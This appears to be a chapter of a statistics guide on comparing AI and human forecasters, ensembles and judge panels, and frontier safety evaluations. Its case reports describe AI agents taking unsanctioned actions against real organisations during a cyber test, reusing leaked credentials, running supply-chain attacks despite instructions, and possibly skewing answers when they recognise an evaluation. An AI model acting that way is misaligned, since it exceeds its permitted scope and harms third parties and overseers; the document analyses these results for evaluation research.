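The original test also finds too many differences in small samples, as Real Statistics' *Diebold-Mariano Test* explains. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published the standard correction in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

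√[ (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n ]

and takes the threshold from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 forecasts one period ahead, the uncorrected statistic has to exceed 2.08 instead of 1.96. For forecasts four periods ahead, it has to exceed 2.32.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotic*, use different thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate close to its stated level even with few forecasts. When they compared surveys of professional economic forecasters with a simple random walk, they found that part of the professionals' apparent advantage was spurious. Their later paper, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2021), shows that strong correlation over time also reduces the test's power.

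The formula for V suits repeated forecasts of one quantity. An AI contest usually has hundreds of questions on different subjects with different closing dates, so the questions have no natural order for calculating the covariances. Treating related questions as clusters makes more sense.

### Counting wins

DelSole and Tippett later recommended a simpler test in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016), which counts how often one forecast is closer to the outcome than the other. If the two forecasts are equally skilful, each question is like the toss of a fair coin, however strongly their errors are correlated. This is the sign test, which leaves out ties, and the calculation is the same as for the discordant items in the comparison of A and B.

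On 30 questions, a forecaster needs 21 wins for a significant result. Two equally skilled forecasters would split the questions 21 to 9 or more unevenly 4.3% of the time, and 20 to 10 or more unevenly 9.9% of the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching 21 wins, a forecaster must have about a 75% chance of winning each question.

DelSole and Tippett plot the count as a random walk that goes up one step for each win and down one for each loss. After N questions, a distance of more than about 2√N steps from zero is significant. The plot also shows when the relative skill changed. In monthly forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, an American model called CFSv2 fell behind all the others within a few years of 1999, shortly after its developers had added new satellite data. The 2√N threshold is valid only for a single check after a number of questions fixed in advance. Someone who checks after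 every question will eventually see the line cross the threshold, even if the forecasters are equally good.

Correlation over time is still a problem, because it makes long runs of wins more common. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, but the conclusions depended on which one they used. They recommend running the test uncorrected and stating plainly that the hypothesis is a series of independent fair coin tosses. They argue that rejecting this hypothesis is useful even if persistence is the reason it fails, because a model that did better last month will probably do better next month. That makes sense for a forecaster choosing which model to use next, but much less for a claim that one system is generally better, since a single unusual episode may have produced most of the wins.

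Counting wins discards the size of each win. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, this loses about a third of the information, so the test needs about 1,230 questions instead of the 785 calculated earlier. But counting wins can be the more powerful test when a few very large differences dominate the average.

In a safety evaluation, the larger problem is that the win count can favour the wrong system. Suppose one system gives each of 30 dangers a 1% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and three of them happen. The first system is closer on the 27 that didn't happen, so it wins the count 27 to 3. But its average Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against 0.090, and so is its log score, at 0.47 against 0.33. The 95%-confident system described earlier would also beat its better-calibrated rival on every question that both got right. Evaluators who care about rare, serious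 mistakes should test the difference in a proper score and use the win count only as a supplement.

### ForecastBench's first results

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which AI systems receive new questions every two weeks, all about events that haven't happened yet. In later rounds, half the standard questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and programs generate the other half from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. In the first round, models answered 1,000 questions. A group of 39 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 500 members of the public answered parts of a random subset of 200.

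The table shows three of the comparisons. The p-values come from resampling the differences between two forecasters' scores, so the comparison is paired.

| Comparison | Average Brier scores | 95% intervals | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 200 questions | 0.096 and 0.122 | 0.076–0.116 and 0.099–0.146 | under 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, 1,000 questions | 0.123 and 0.126 | 0.117–0.129 and 0.120–0.132 | 0.096 |
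| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 1,000 questions | 0.123 and 0.128 | 0.117–0.129 and 0.122–0.133 | under 0.01 |

The intervals overlap in all three rows, but two of the differences are significant.

There are more scored forecasts than questions because Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of each database question at several dates. The 200 questions produced 498 scored forecasts, and the 1,000 questions produced 6,389. Half of the 1,000 were also combinations of two other questions in the set. A p-value calculated as if all these forecasts were independent would be too small, which matters most for the narrow gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

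ForecastBench also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the superforecasters on 31% of questions. The public's median forecast was more accurate than the superforecasters on only 22%, although its Brier score (0.121) was slightly better than Claude's.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, before most of today's AI systems existed. A later system can have a better average score just because its questions were easier. To allow for this, FRI subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For market questions, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price. For database questions, FRI fits a model with one term for each forecaster and one for each question.

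The second method resembles the models of ability and difficulty used to compare systems on safety tests. It links different sets of questions through forecasters who answered some questions from each set. Unlike those models, it assumes that a forecaster's advantage in Brier points is the same on easy and hard questions.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) used the adjusted scores to compare superforecasters (0.081) with the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101). The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison relies entirely on other models to link them. They also found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

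In July 2026, FRI announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading AI entry, Cassi, was slightly ahead of the superforecasters, but the one-sided p-value was 0.41. FRI says the results fit parity better than AI superiority. Showing parity would require an equivalence test with a margin.

In an independent reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much better each forecaster did than the market on market questions that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), based on only 57 questions. Cassi's was 0.0220 better (0.0055 to 0.0403). They answered different questions, so their errors should be roughly independent, which makes Cassi's lead over the superforecasters 0.005, with an interval from about −0.020 to 0.029. Cassi could therefore be worse than the superforecasters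 by as much as GPT-4.5 was when FRI reported that the humans were still ahead.

In the superforecasters' overall score, the 57 market questions together also have the same weight as the 521 results on database questions. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a database result, and the market questions probably contribute much of the uncertainty.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price, with a correction that limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better than the price. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark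 from the start. But FRI drew attention to Cassi because of its high score on the same contest, so Cassi's p-value is probably too small.

Other checks mostly support the difficulty adjustment. In FRI's simulations, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. In the real data, forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%, so the mix of questions can affect the result. Dominus estimates that this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

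The published index can still mislead readers who compare scores from different dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 without any change in their forecasts, because newer questions had raised the average difficulty used to calculate it. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but it is right that the comparison isn't head-to-head. FRI has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

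### Metaculus's tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters on the same questions. It tests one team of strong bots against one team of professionals, which avoids dozens of separate comparisons. For its first tournament, Metaculus planned to give related questions lower weights, because one event can settle several of them, and to use a weighted t-test on the differences between the two teams' scores.

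Metaculus's summary, *AI forecasting in 2026*, gives the results of four quarterly tournaments. The score is 100 times the average difference in log score, and it is negative when the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots minus professionals | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
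| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |

A difference of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Three of the four results are significant. The largest gap, in Q2 2025, isn't significantly larger than the smallest, in Q4 2024 (p is about 0.10). If the four tournaments were independent, their combined average would be about −15, with an interval from −20 to −10, which is much more informative than the result from any one quarter.

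Bots look better in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. Most of the other entrants had answered too few questions to build up a high total.

As of May 2026, the best individual model on Metaculus's continuing leaderboard was still about 16 points behind the professionals. This doesn't necessarily contradict FRI's result two months later, because the human forecasters and the questions are different. Metaculus's questions include numerical and multiple-choice forecasts, while ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, half of them generated from databases.

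Metaculus is sceptical of claims that AI systems match top forecasters on questions that have already been settled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that the ideal test uses questions about the future, but waiting for the answers can take months or years. Researchers who use old questions instead have to make sure that neither the model's training data nor its search results reveal the answers.

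Even without leaks, some of these tests are far too small. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. If the per-question score differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 24,000 independent questions. The AIA Forecaster team also ran a live test against market prices on 64 questions and said this was too few to tell the two apart. Under the same assumption, 64 questions would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.035, which is larger than the gap between superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ForecastBench's first round.

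## Experiments with ensembles of forecasts and of judges

Researchers can rarely tell from a few dozen questions which of two forecasters is better, so they often combine forecasters instead of choosing between them. Testers who don't know which judge to trust do the same with judges. An ensemble combines several forecasts, or the outputs of several models or judges, into one result.

### Why averaging helps

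Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.070. The average forecast is 76.7%, which scores 0.054. The difference of 0.016 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts around their average. For any set of forecasts and either outcome,

score of the average forecast = average score − variance of the forecasts.

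*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Averaging therefore never does worse than the members do on average, but it can easily do worse than the best member, which scored 0.01 here.

An ensemble benefits from members whose errors point in different directions, and more spread doesn't always improve its score. If a fourth model had forecast 10%, the variance would have risen from 0.016 to 0.095, but the average forecast would have fallen to 60% and its score would have worsened to 0.16. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) warns against reading the identity to mean that more spread is better.

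### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

If M members have errors of equal variance and a correlation of r between any two, the ensemble is worth

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent members. This is the design effect for related test items again, with members in place of items. Five judges at r = 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones, so the standard error from judging falls by only 18% for five times the cost. Even an unlimited number of such judges would count as 1/0.6, or 1.7.

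*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that, for raw errors, the formula gives a ratio of variances only if all members have the same error variance. When they don't, the average can be less accurate than the best member alone. For example, if two forecasters have typical errors of 5 and 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, their average has a typical error of 6.8 points, which is worse than the better forecaster's 5.

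### How alike the errors of language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choices among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and designs. A panel of the best models from different companies may therefore share more errors than its mix of companies suggests.

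Some wrong options tempt everybody, so random choice is an easy baseline to exceed. These rates also aren't the correlations the formula requires. In a third experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that value, five judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because any mistake in the human rating appears as an error that all the models share.

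*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models answered wrongly. All 37 gave the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more. This agreement may reflect shared misconceptions, but a few cases could be mistakes in the answer key.

A high correlation between forecast probabilities is less informative, because two good forecasters will both favour the stronger team. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.943 between seven models' football forecasts. The gain from averaging them is easier to interpret. The equal-weight ensemble's Brier score was 0.0047 better than the average member's, although the best and worst models were 0.040 apart. The ensemble's score did not differ significantly from any of the seven models' scores after Holm's correction.

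### Ways to combine forecasts

A linear pool averages its members' probabilities, while a logarithmic pool averages their log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights, the two give similar results unless one member is very confident.

| Method | Forecasts of 60%, 80% and 90% | Forecasts of 10%, 10% and 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 76.7% | 6.7% |
| Median | 80.0% | 10.0% |
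| Logarithmic pool | 79.1% | 1.1% |

In the last column, one model assigns the danger a very low probability, which pulls the logarithmic pool down to about a ninth of what the other two forecast. That is right if the model has information the others lack, but language models are often overconfident. For estimates of rare harm, the linear pool or the median is the safer default.

Analysts can also give members unequal weights. Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score on past questions, leaving out each question in turn to check the result. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each member by the probability that it is the correct model, given the data. With equal priors, the weights are proportional to

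e^(−total log score).

This method assumes that one of the members is correct, and it can give that member nearly all the weight well before the data justify it. Suppose two forecasters' average log scores differ by 0.05 over 100 questions. The higher-scoring forecaster gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the other, and so 99.3% of the total. But if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the average difference is only 1.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.10).

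*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that analysts build several models of the same AI risk and average them, citing the use of Bayesian model averaging in climience science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. Weather forecasters see new outcomes every day, which they can use to weight their models. Catastrophic AI risks have produced almost no outcomes, so the weights would stay close to the analysts' initial assumptions.

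### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Errors in estimating the weights make the combined forecast worse. For an ensemble of M members, fitting the M − 1 free weights to n past questions raises the expected squared error on new questions by a fraction of roughly (M − 1)/n, which is 15% for ten members and 60 questions.

The gain from perfect weights is often smaller. Suppose one forecaster's error variance is 20% larger than another's and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 72% and 28%, but they reduce the squared error by only 2.3% compared with equal weights. Fitted weights could be expected to match equal weights only after more than 40 past questions.

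Economists have long seen this result in practice and call it the forecast combination puzzle. James Stock and Mark Watson named it in 2004, after simple averages of forecasts of output growth in seven countries had done better than more elaborate combinations. In 2013, DelSole and colleagues combined seasonal weather forecasts from five climate models and found that unequal weights were not significantly better than equal ones over most of the globe. A test on a short record can miss a real advantage, but forecasters with the same short record could not have found the right weights either.

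*AIA Forecaster* fits weights for combining an AI system's forecasts with market prices on a set of prediction-market questions. The system got a weight of 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00, so the data were compatible with both equal weights and ignoring the market. On questions left out of the fit, the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system alone (0.075) but better than the market (0.097). On another benchmark, the system did worse than the market and got only about a third of the weight, yet the combination beat both, so a less accurate forecast can still be worth including.

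### Crowds of language models

In the best-known early experiment, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, three times each, and took the median of all the answers to each question. The models' median had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the median of a crowd of 925 people (p = 0.85). The models' median was significantly better than always answering 50% (p = 0.026).

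The evidence for the title's claim that the ensemble rivals human crowds is weak. The equivalence test used a margin of 0.081, which Schoenegger and colleagues did not preregister and call quite wide. That margin is three times the gap between superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ForecastBench's first round. The degrees of freedom also show that the test treated the two crowds as if they had answered different questions, which loses the precision of a paired comparison.

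GPT-4 alone scored 0.15 (lower is better), which was better than the 12-model crowd. Luck probably contributed, because GPT-4 was the best of 12 models on only 31 questions. But the crowd also gave every model equal weight, including the weakest, which scored 0.38.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. A plain average of each model's first forecast and the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. Letting the models decide how much weight to give the crowd was therefore no improvement on equal weights. The reported p-values (0.011 and 0.001) are too small, because the test counted three runs on each question as separate questions.

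Douven tested the same idea with 15 newer models and 254 questions from the prediction site Manifold, without letting the models search the internet. The main analysis used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the 15 forecasts | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
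| Average of the 15 forecasts | 0.313 |
| Median of the 15 forecasts | 0.343 |

Here the fitted weights, which Douven estimated from 160 earlier questions, clearly beat equal weights. Douven attributes this to models whose errors complement each other. A simpler explanation is that the models were overconfident and the regression moved their forecasts towards 50%. Douven also found a formula that uses only two models and scores 0.243, almost as well as the regression. That formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, which fits the simpler explanation. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions. This fits too, because moving forecasts towards 50% makes the score slightly worse on each correct forecast but much better on each bad miss.

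Douven's direct evidence for complementary errors is that models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights. The rank correlation was 0.48, which with 15 models gives a p-value of about 0.07. Someone who suspects overconfidence could instead shrink the average forecast by a single fitted number, which takes far less data to estimate than 15 weights.

The experiment also shows how old questions can distort a comparison. On the original 208 questions, many of which had resolved before some models' training ended, the average forecast of five small models scored 36% worse than that of ten large commercial ones. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%.

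Later work focuses on which models to combine. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) studies combinations of weaker models on ForecastBench. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve an ensemble more than a stronger one that duplicates existing members. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* examines how to allocate a fixed number of forecasts per question, and finds that the strongest frontier models make very similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a fine-tuned open model differ more from the rest. Choosing members is therefore harder, because testers need enough past questions to estimate correlations as well as accuracy.

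### Panels of judges

When judges give verdicts instead of probabilities, testers usually take a majority vote. Suppose, as before, that a judge misses 10% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. The table shows how a panel of five such judges would perform. In the correlated panels, all five judges are assumed to give the same verdict for the same reason in 60% of cases and to err independently in the rest.

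| Rule | Failures missed | Acceptable responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 2% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Majority of five, r = 0.6 | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Any one of five flags, r = 0.6 | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The panel would be close to perfect if the judges' errors were independent, but more than half the mistakes remain when the errors are correlated. Counting a failure whenever any judge flags one barely reduces the misses and quadruples the false alarms. For A and B, replacing one judge with a majority vote of five at r = 0.6 would widen the expected gap in verdicts from 4.0 to 4.2 points.

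*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between nine model judges' errors on about 1,000 items with known labels. The correlation averaged 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. Having people check only the items on which judges disagree, which is a common plan, could miss many of these 51. The items don't appear to be safety tests, so a safety team would need to measure its own panel against human labels.

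A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These models were answering legal questions rather than judging responses, but a judge that has to check facts has a similar task.

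Panels still did better than single judges in the *CyclicJudge* experiment, and they help most when the judges have different preferences, for example when each favors answers from its own developer's models.

Panels of judges help less against a bias that Kim and colleagues found when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself. If model A makes the same mistakes as the panel and model B makes different ones, A will look better than it is.

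### Simulated experts in AI risk estimates

Some risk estimates need numbers that no test provides, such as how much an AI system raises the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. Researchers traditionally get these numbers with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give their answers, discuss their reasons, and answer again. Human panels take months, so some teams now ask language models to play the experts.

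*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates by nine human cybersecurity experts with estimates by five personas, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, for one ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these factors, so errors in the same direction compound. If three factors are each half their true value, their product is an eighth of its true value. The human experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts', though nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

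The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) measured the sources of this disagreement. Different personas on the same model gave first estimates 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement after discussion is a poor measure of the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the spread before discussion and the differences between models instead.

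Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on known numbers. A panel of five personas saw how often other AI agents had succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the rate for an agent that had been left out. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the other agents' average. The personas' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Errors of this size are acceptable for a rough risk model, but they are larger than the 4-point difference between A and B.

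Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe. More capable models might recognise such an exercise and skew their answers. Adding more such models to the panel wouldn't solve that problem.

### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

A larger ensemble has an advantage that has nothing to do with the quality of its members. Suppose a team runs a forecasting agent k times, counts how often it answers "yes", and uses that share as its probability. If the agent says "yes" with probability p on each run, and y is the outcome (1 or 0), then

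expected Brier score = (p − y)² + p(1 − p)/k.

The last term is answer noise. At p = 30%, it adds 0.042 with five runs and 0.004 with 50. The same agent would therefore look 0.038 better with 50 runs, which is more than the difference between superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To correct for this, evaluators subtract an estimate of the extra term from the score on each question. If p̂ is the observed share of "yes" answers, the estimate is

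p̂(1 − p̂) / (k − 1).

The divisor is k − 1 because p̂(1 − p̂) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p). If 3 of 10 runs say "yes" and the event doesn't happen, the raw score is 0.090 and the corrected score is 0.090 − 0.21/9 = 0.067. Meteorologists call the corrected score a fair score. It estimates what the agent would score with unlimited runs, and calculating it requires at least two runs.

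When each run gives a probability instead of a yes or no, evaluators divide the sample variance of the k forecasts by k and subtract the result from the average forecast's score. For the forecasts of 60%, 80% and 90%, this lowers the score from 0.054 to 0.047, the expected score of a very large crowd of similar models. The correction assumes that the members are random draws from one pool, so it doesn't apply to a panel chosen for its variety.

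Evaluators should correct the scores for noise when they want to compare the underlying systems. A developer that will run its system five times per question in practice should use the uncorrected score from five runs, because its users will experience that noise.

Ensemble size has an even stronger effect on the share of questions that at least one member gets right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* takes the 98.4% reached by its 15 models as a sign that the group collectively knows the answer, but 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would reach 98.7%.

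### Shared mistakes, and which member is better

Averaging can't remove an error that all members of an ensemble make. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware estimates, the briefing listed the share of victims who pay and the average amount they pay. The question asked for the amount, but four of the five simulated experts on each of two models started from the product of the two numbers, which is much lower. Both panels agreed on an estimate that was far too low, so using five personas and a second developer's model didn't expose the mistake. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the experts' reasoning, and rewording the question largely fixed it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, half of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong came from calling something a contradiction when it wasn't, which only comparison with the correct labels could reveal.

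A good ensemble also doesn't show which of its members is better. In Douven's regression, the size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.08), and nine of the 15 weights were negative. A large weight can mean that a model is accurate, that its errors differ from the others', or that it is wrong in a predictable way. To choose between A and B, a developer still has to compare them directly, and even a panel of perfect judges wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only 150 requests.

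## Case reports: small differences in actual frontier safety evaluations

Tests of agents are often much shorter than 150 requests because a single run can take hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, often gives a model only about ten attempts at a simulated network. When evaluators publish how many runs they did and how many succeeded or failed, readers can redo the comparison.

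### Ten attempts at one network

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

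The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as the older one, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37. The 95% Newcombe-Wilson interval for the gap runs from −12 to +60 percentage points. The newer checkpoint would have needed to finish 9 of 10 attempts for the difference to be significant. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs per model would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take almost 50 runs per model.

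GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint each scored 3 of 10, but this is just as weak as evidence that they are equally capable. The interval for the gap runs from −36 to +36 points.

AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the older checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not say how many attempts the older checkpoint made. If it also made ten, this range alone gives p = 0.21, and an exact test that combines the two ranges gives p = 0.07. AISI's statement that the newer checkpoint "delivered stronger cyber results" accurately describes these results. Together, the two ranges make a real improvement fairly plausible, though the 6 against 3 on the first range does not do so on its own.

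Showing that a capability exists takes much less data. One success is enough to show that a model can finish the range, so AISI could conclude from three completed runs that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Failures are less conclusive, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 26%. A developer whose safety plan depends on whether a model can do something at all should act on the first success, without waiting for a significant difference from the previous model.

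The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. This six-step gap is significant if the standard deviation between runs is below about 6.4 steps. AISI's chart shows a band from the worst run to the best, which for ten runs is on average about 3.1 standard deviations wide. As a rough check, the gap is significant if both bands are less than about 20 steps wide.

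These bands run from the worst result to the best, so adding runs can widen them but never narrow them, unlike confidence intervals, which get narrower with more runs. For three of the models, AISI made 15 runs up to a budget of 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Having fewer runs would by itself shrink the band by about a third on average, even if the models were no more consistent at the larger budget.

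Token budgets can also create a difference between models. In AISI's set of narrower cyber tasks, only six would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 solved only five that reliably. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

### Counting runs instead of actions

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, giving the agents live internet access. It wanted them to attack only a simulated network, but in 10 of the runs they took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from the same run, so the other nine runs were all Mythos 5's.

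| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that takes one such action is likely to take more in the same run, so the 19 actions are not independent. If they were, and both models were equally prone to them, each action would have a 55% chance of being Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5 had 43 of the 78 runs. A split as uneven as 17 to 2 would then give p = 0.002. Counting runs with at least one such action gives 9 of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for the other model, with p = 0.02. The difference is 18 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 33.

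The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In a statement about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) says that Sol used an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. If Sol would have done nothing wrong without it, the fairer count is nine runs for Mythos 5 against none for Sol, and p falls to 0.003. But if only five of Mythos 5's nine runs would have gone wrong without help from earlier runs, p rises to 0.22. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by resetting the environment between runs, which is much easier in a closed simulation than on the public internet.

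The clean results are weak evidence about the other five models. Each had about nine runs, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a failure rate of up to 28%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

AISI later compared models in simulated cyber challenges. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models sometimes took unsanctioned actions and that Mythos 5 did so most often. These new data support the original ranking. However, Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Evaluators can calculate the failure rate twice, counting unfinished runs first as safe and then as failures. If the models keep the same order both times, the unfinished runs don't affect the ranking.

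### Large gaps on short tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested in a simulation whether the model would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

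The article gives no run counts, but the percentages narrow them down. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the test, mentions 90 scenarios used to measure behaviour. One run per scenario can't give 29.2%, since 26 of 90 is 28.9% and 27 of 90 is 30.0%. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The table shows the interval for the 23-point gap under three possible designs.

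| Assumed design | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 48 independent runs per model | 8 to 38 points |
| 96 independent runs per model | 12 to 33 points |
| 90 scenarios, ten runs of each, with ρ = 0.5 within a scenario | 15 to 31 points |

Even with 48 runs per model, Fisher's test gives p = 0.006, so chance is unlikely to explain Astra's higher rate, although the size of the gap is very uncertain. But the test result for the smaller difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 depends on the missing run counts. The p-value is 0.24 with 48 runs per model and 0.03 with 96.

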